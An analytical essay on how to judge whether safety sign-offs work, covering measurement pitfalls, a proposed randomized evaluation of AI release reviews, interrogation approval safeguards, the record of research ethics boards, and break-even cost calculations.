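Counts of defects and near misses are a useful substitute for counts of disasters only if a review that lowers them also reduces serious harm. The defects and near misses must be among the causes of that harm, and the review must remove the dangerous ones as well as the trivial ones. A review that fixes 90 spelling mistakes and leaves ten fatal errors cuts defects by 90 per cent without saving anyone. The count must also be hard to lower by other means, such as classifying a defect as a harmless feature.

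For decades, construction companies have judged their safety by the rate of "recordable" injuries, which includes any injury that needs more than first aid. This rate is a poor substitute for measuring serious harm. Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of records and found no discernible link between it and deaths. A cut finger that needs stitches counts the same as a death, and a near miss that could have killed someone doesn't count at all. The inspection studies also counted injuries of very different severity together, so they can't show whether inspections prevented deaths.

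A company can check a substitute measure against its own past releases. If releases with more serious defects did not cause more incidents, the company should look for another measure before it spends two years collecting data on defects.

### Four ways to be misled

Organisations often introduce a sign-off after an accident, when the number of accidents is likely to fall anyway. Imagine 100 equally safe sites that average two accidents a year. In any year, about five of them will have five or more accidents by chance. If managers impose a sign-off on those five, their accidents will probably drop back to about two each the next year, even if the sign-off does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Researchers can avoid mistaking it for an effect of the sign-off by choosing at random which sites get one, or by comparing the bad sites with others that had an equally bad year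 but did not get the sign-off.

Better reporting can make a useful safeguard look harmful, because more of the harm is recorded. Better monitoring after a pause in AI training can have the same effect. Levine describes how injury rates reported by very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. He and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' injury logs, because an inspection does not change the incentive to file a claim.

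To detect displacement, researchers have to measure harm in places the rule doesn't cover. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* describes how to do this using the federal lottery, by tracking uninspected workplaces that belong to the same company as a selected one or are near it. A rise in injuries there would suggest displacement, while a fall would suggest that managers had learned from the inspection or feared being inspected next.

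Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. GAO avoided this by disguising its proposal as a real one. An organisation can tell reviewers that it sometimes plants faults, but not when. If reviewers spend much longer on the planted files than on ordinary ones, they have probably recognised the planted files, and the test will overstate their detection rate.

### A plan for an AI release review

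Suppose that a company makes 20 major releases a year and another 200 smaller changes, such as giving an existing model a new tool. It could evaluate its review over two years as follows:

1. Before starting, the company and an outside research group agree on what counts as a serious defect, and on the result that would lead the company to change or drop the fuller review. The outside group will publish the findings whatever they are.
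2. Each smaller change gets the current review, and a computer assigns half of them to a fuller one. Any change that could give a model dangerous abilities gets the fuller review automatically and stays out of the comparison.
3. For 90 days after each change, outside testers search for serious defects without knowing which review it had. With about 200 changes in each group, the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent.
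4. Every major release gets the fuller review. A second panel tests the model before reading the staff's report. Both panels record the dangers they find, their decision, and the chance that the company will have to withdraw the model within 90 days.
5. The outside group plants 40 faulty files among the real ones, along with 40 sound ones. A faulty file might hide a failed test behind a good average. The group withdraws each file once the reviewers have decided, before anyone can act on it.
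6. Staff search the records of training and internal use with the same tools throughout, in case the harm has moved there or the tests themselves are causing it.

If the company excludes many changes as too dangerous for the comparison, it will have to run the study for longer or pool its results with another developer's. Comparing smaller changes also can't show how well the review prevents catastrophes. Even forty major releases without a catastrophe would leave an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the risk per release. The planted files and the second panel would at least show whether reviewers notice the kinds of danger that could lead to a catastrophe.

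### A plan for interrogation approval

No agency may expose a detainee to abuse to create a comparison group. Bans on coercive techniques and all other existing safeguards must stay in force for everyone throughout the study.

The evaluators can still test the approvers with invented plans for invented detainees. Some plans would request a banned technique, some would propose a lawful technique for a person whose medical notes make it dangerous, and some would be sound. An outside official would withdraw every test plan as soon as the approvers had decided, so that no interrogator could carry it out or copy it. Copying has happened before, when the CIA's plan for Ridha al-Najjar became a model for the treatment of other detainees.

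To learn what happens after approval, the agency would record every session from start to finish, and people outside its chain of command would compare a random sample of the recordings with the approved plans. Independent doctors would examine every detainee in private, on arrival and regularly afterwards. The statistics would require only a random sample of detainees, but everyone should be examined because the examinations also protect them. Anyone who found signs of abuse would have the power to stop the interrogation and a duty to report the abuse at once, even if waiting for more cases would make the results clearer.

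If thorough examinations of 60 detainees found no abuse, the upper bound on the risk would be about 5 per cent per detainee. That figure would apply to the whole system, including the lawyers, doctors and recordings, so it could not show how much the approval contributed.

Evaluators can make a comparison when the agency adds a protection, such as an independent reviewer who can refuse a plan. If the agency can add reviewers everywhere at once, it should, and the evaluators can use an interrupted time series. If it has too few qualified reviewers, it can draw lots to decide which sites start first. This is fair and lets the evaluators compare sites that have a reviewer with sites still waiting for one. Any site with signs of abuse would get a reviewer first or stop interrogating people.

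The evaluators would also have to follow each detainee from the moment of capture, including during car journeys, hours missing from the custody record, and transfers to another agency or country. Complaints may rise at first because detainees can now reach someone who will listen, so the evaluators should check complaints against the medical examinations before concluding that treatment has worsened.

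## Whether to require a sign-off before its effect is known

Studies like these can take years, and organisations usually have to decide whether to require a sign-off before anyone has studied its effect. The United States decided in 1974 to require one for medical research, and researchers there generally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), also called a research ethics board, before they can experiment on people. Half a century later, nobody seems to have measured how much harm these boards prevent.

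### Fifty years of research ethics boards

Congress introduced the requirement because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the US Public Health Service recorded the course of the disease in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered more than 40 studies of American institutional review boards (IRBs). Grady later said in CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs* that none of the studies had tried to measure how effective the boards were.

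*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study of what boards discussed in 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits. This suggests that boards pay more attention to the consent form than to the risks, though members may have weighed the risks and benefits privately before the meeting.

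Two federal agencies, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration, oversee about 2,300 institutional review boards. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), their inspections check whether boards follow the rules, and OHRP inspects fewer than 1 per cent of its boards each year. Basic records are also unreliable. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined number of studies for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did.

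Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998. GAO accepted that it would be difficult. There is no validated measure of protection, and a board's contribution is hard to separate from that of the researchers, their institution and the company paying for the study.

GAO recommended that the agencies consult experts on how to measure effectiveness and adopt measures "as appropriate". The agencies held meetings in 2023 and 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, even though the health department had adopted no new measure. The other three recommendations, about records and inspections, were still open in December 2025. OHRP said staff cuts had slowed its work. The FDA had made more progress and planned to inspect independent boards at least every five years. These boards review about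 half of the research it regulates.

### Do the boards cost more lives than they save?

Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, argues in *The Python's Embrace* (2012) that ethics boards cause deaths by slowing research. One example is SUPPORT, a trial of breathing treatments for very premature babies. All 18 boards that reviewed it required parental consent, although doctors routinely gave the same treatments without specific consent. Obtaining consent cost the project $200,000. Recruitment took 48 months, but could have taken 18 if the researchers had enrolled three-quarters of the eligible babies they missed.

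The babies they missed were also more likely to die. Their mothers were less likely to be white or to have health insurance, so the results may apply less well to the families who most need help.

Whitney and Carl Schneider, a law professor, had earlier estimated the cost of delay in ISIS-2, a trial of drugs for heart attacks. American hospitals enrolled patients more slowly than British ones, which the two men attributed to stricter American consent rules. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation:

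*lives lost = eligible patients per month × share saved by the drugs × months of delay × share who get the drugs*

An eight-month delay would lead to about 6,500 deaths if there were 19,633 patients a month, 75 per cent of them received the treatment, and it saved 5.6 per cent of those treated. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* gives other estimates for the same trial, ranging from 3,600 to 10,000.

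Hunter thinks this method greatly exaggerates how many deaths the review caused. Researchers should obtain meaningful consent whether or not a board insists on it, so the time this takes is not a delay caused by the review. If only a quarter of the delay came from needless procedure, the estimate would fall to about 1,600 deaths. ISIS-2 was also unusually successful, and delaying a trial of a useless new drug causes no deaths.

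His other objection is that researchers don't sit idle while they wait for approval. In the Australian state of New South Wales, applications spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, and researchers could use that time for other projects. This is a good reason not to add up the delays to every trial as if all work had stopped. But patients still lose if a researcher has to put off an important trial and spends the time on a minor one.

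These objections make the estimate of 6,500 look too high, but they don't show that the boards prevent more deaths than they cause. Hunter admits that the evidence of benefit is weak. The best evidence he found was indirect and came from the problems that ethics committees raise in their letters to researchers, most of which are relatively minor.

The evidence that sign-offs are a burden is also limited. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review boards were likely to be a burden only when several local boards reviewed the same study.

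Schneider wants to abolish the boards. He told Inside Higher Ed that the system was "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". *Research Censorship on Campus*, in The New Rambler Review, reports his view that boards make sense only as a response to scandals like Tuskegee, and that such scandals are rare. Defenders can answer that they may be rare because of the boards. Tuskegee is strong evidence that researchers' own judgment is not enough protection, but it can't show that a board would have stopped the study, since a board of like-minded officials might have approved it.

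*Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons both to believe that research ethics boards protect people and to question it. Its title refers to an old joke that nobody has run a controlled trial of parachutes. Such a trial is unnecessary because almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, but we don't know how many research participants would be harmed if studies didn't need a board's approval.

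Politicians have changed the rules without that knowledge. After a congressional committee criticised the boards in 1998, institutions that broke the rules risked losing permission to do any federally funded research (Undark, 2024). In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (September 2026) reported that the health department was preparing to loosen the rules because it thought they no longer suited modern research. Gill opposes the plan, but neither she nor the department has evidence of how many people the present rules protect.

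### Reasons to require an unproven sign-off

The best reason to require a sign-off before its effect is known is that some harm is irreversible. A government can abolish a useless review after two years, but it can't bring back people who died in a dangerous experiment. This argument is weaker where the activity under review might save lives, because patients may die waiting for a new treatment.

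A sign-off may also be cheap. According to Bioethics Today's *Jeremy Sugarman*, an older study of American medical centres estimated that an ethics review cost roughly $400 to $600. That is tiny beside the cost of a large trial, but it covers only what the board spends. Researchers in the SUPPORT study spent $200,000 on consent alone, so a fair estimate must include the work that reviewers create for everyone else.

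Approvals leave a record for later investigators. Much of what we know about the failures in the CIA programme comes from its own plans and cables. But an organisation can require a record without requiring permission, as New York's police did for stops.

A sign-off can make the approver answerable, but only if someone outside the chain of approval can impose consequences. A named approver has a reason to be careful, and injured people know whose decision to challenge. But approval can also protect the people who asked for it. The CIA's interrogators could point to headquarters' consent, and government lawyers cited medical monitoring to argue that the techniques were legal.

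### Reasons to wait

An unproven sign-off may give false assurance. Undark reports that approval by an ethics board is "not a promise" of protection, but a volunteer could easily take it for one. In a 2009 undercover investigation, the US Government Accountability Office registered a fictitious ethics board with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). OHRP later added website notices explaining that registration doesn't mean it has checked a board's competence. Stating accurately what a review covers takes little effort and may reduce the problem, though many volunteers will never see such a notice.

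Reviews can also divert effort from better controls. When GAO considered recommending a minimum number of inspections of review boards, FDA officials objected that this would leave fewer staff to inspect the researchers who run the trials. That is a serious objection if inspecting researchers protects people better. But managers who abolish a review may not spend the savings on safety at all. An AI company might simply release its models sooner. Critics of a review should therefore say which control would receive the money and who would make sure it did.

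Delay is easier to reduce than critics sometimes suggest. Reviewers can start while a team is still preparing, and an organisation can let work go ahead without waiting for sign-off in a genuine emergency. Since 2020, most federally funded American studies that span several institutions have needed approval from only one board, which deals with the burden Silberman and Kahn identified. Setting reviewers a strict deadline is riskier, since those who are short of time may approve a plan without reading it.

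The hardest objection to answer is that organisations rarely remove a requirement once it exists, so safety clutter builds up. Revised federal rules have narrowed ethics review a little by exempting more kinds of low-risk study, but the boards have lasted for decades without a test of their effectiveness. A promise to drop a new review if it proves useless therefore deserves some scepticism.

### How much harm must a review prevent?

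Suppose that an AI release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million in harm, which gives an expected harm of $1 million. If a review costs $200,000, it has to cut the expected harm by 20 per cent to pay for itself:

*break-even reduction = cost of the review ÷ (chance of harm × size of the harm)*

False assurance makes it harder for a sign-off to break even. If approval leads staff to take risks that raise the remaining harm by a tenth, reviewers must remove about 27 per cent of the original harm to achieve a net cut of 20 per cent, because 1.1 × (1 − 0.27) is roughly 0.8. The sign-off in the earlier worked example, which cut harm by about 16 per cent overall, would save $164,000 per release but cost $200,000.

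The answer is even more sensitive to the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Harm the reviewers must remove |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| False assurance adds a tenth to the remaining harm | 27% |
| False assurance adds a quarter | 36% |
| Delay costs another $150,000 | 35% |
| The chance of harm is 5% | 4% |
| The harm would be $1 billion | 2% |
| The chance of harm is 0.1% | The review cannot pay for itself |

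In the last row, the expected harm is only $100,000, so even a perfect review would cost twice what it saved.

A company that is unsure of the chance of harm can use the average of its estimates. If 0.1 per cent and 1.9 per cent seem equally likely, the average is 1 per cent and the review still needs to cut harm by 20 per cent. But this method fails if reviewers do worst with the most dangerous models. Suppose they prevent 30 per cent of the harm when the chance is 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent when it is 1.9 per cent. The average reduction is 20 per cent, but the review saves only $110,000 on average, which is not enough. Nearly all the harm comes from the higher-risk case, where reviewers prevent a smaller share of it.

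The case for a review also depends on who pays for the harm. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $100 million, its own expected loss is $100,000, which is less than the review would cost. The public would still gain from any review that cut the harm by more than a fifth. This is a good argument for making such a review compulsory, since a company that considers only its own costs would not choose it.

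A simple average can understate the case for review where the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Many people would reasonably pay more than $1 million to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million, just as they pay for insurance. The calculation also requires a monetary value for deaths and injuries, which people disagree about.

### Acts that no approval can permit

A break-even test is useful for deciding how to carry out a permissible act more safely, but it is the wrong test for torture, which international law forbids without exception, even in war or a public emergency. Neither better reviewers nor an estimate that torture would save money or lives can make it permissible.

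Even if medical checks halved the injuries among prisoners under torture, a reviewer should refuse any interrogation plan that includes torture. Whatever is lost by refusing the plan does not count against the review. Hunter similarly argues that researchers must respect people's right to decide whether to take part in a study, even if no board checks that they do.

Reviewers may still have to decide whether an act falls under a ban, and people who want approval have a reason to prefer a narrow interpretation, like the one the Justice Department gave the CIA in 2002. A rule that names the forbidden acts, as the Army Field Manual does, is harder to interpret narrowly. A government with a limited budget could then use cost-benefit analysis to decide how to enforce the ban, for example by comparing how much abuse cameras, lawyers or independent doctors would prevent.

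Some rules that look like outright bans allow exceptions. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a July 2026 US policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as work that could make a biological agent more harmful and have serious consequences for society. But research that may fall into this category can receive funding after an enhanced review, which includes a risk-benefit assessment and scrutiny by an independent body. The quality of the sign-off matters a great deal because reviewers can let a project go ahead.

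### Four policies for an unproven sign-off

Where an act is permissible but dangerous, an organisation has four main options. They differ most in what happens if good evidence never arrives.

| Policy | While the effect is unknown | If good evidence never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Require and evaluate | The review applies | The review continues |
| Require with an expiry date | The review applies | The review ends |
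| Demand proof first | There is no review | There is still no review |
| Use physical or technical limits instead | The limits apply | The limits continue |

Requiring a review and evaluating it can be worthwhile even if the review will probably lose money at first. If a review of the release with $1 million in expected harm is equally likely to cut that harm by 40 per cent or, through false assurance, to raise it by 10 per cent, it saves $150,000 on average and costs $200,000. A company with 20 such releases a year can therefore expect to lose $1 million by trying the review for a year.

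If the trial shows clearly which effect is real, the company can keep the review only if it helps. Before the trial, the company therefore has a 50% chance of gaining $200,000 per release, which averages $2 million a year. A real trial would seldom give such a clear answer within a year, but the example shows why the information can be worth more than the first year's losses.

If a sign-off is required before its effect is known, that effect may never be evaluated. A consortium of specialists formed in 2018 is trying to develop measures for ethics boards, work that the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* calls "long overdue". An organisation that introduces a sign-off should set aside money for a study and appoint an outside evaluator before the first approval.

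An expiry date, or sunset clause, puts more pressure on the review's supporters, because the requirement ends unless they can justify renewing it. The date should depend on how long a useful study would take. The plan for an AI company described earlier needs about two years and 400 smaller changes, so a one-year limit could end a good review for lack of data. Renewal can also become a formality, so the organisation should decide in advance what result would justify it. Where the harm would be irreversible, it would be safer to require a replacement precaution before the review lapses.

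Demanding proof that a sign-off works before requiring it is reasonable when harm is common, minor and easy to reverse. A software company, for example, can test a new approval committee on a few hundred routine changes before imposing it on everyone. When the harm is catastrophic, nobody could collect enough cases to prove that a review works, so demanding proof first means never requiring one. People who insist on proof before adding a safeguard should also ask for evidence before removing one.

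Physical and technical limits, such as OpenAI's barrier between its training systems and the internet, are often better than sign-offs, though they need testing too. Staff would still need a sign-off to lift a limit, for instance to test a model that needs internet access, but reviewers would have far fewer cases and more time for each.
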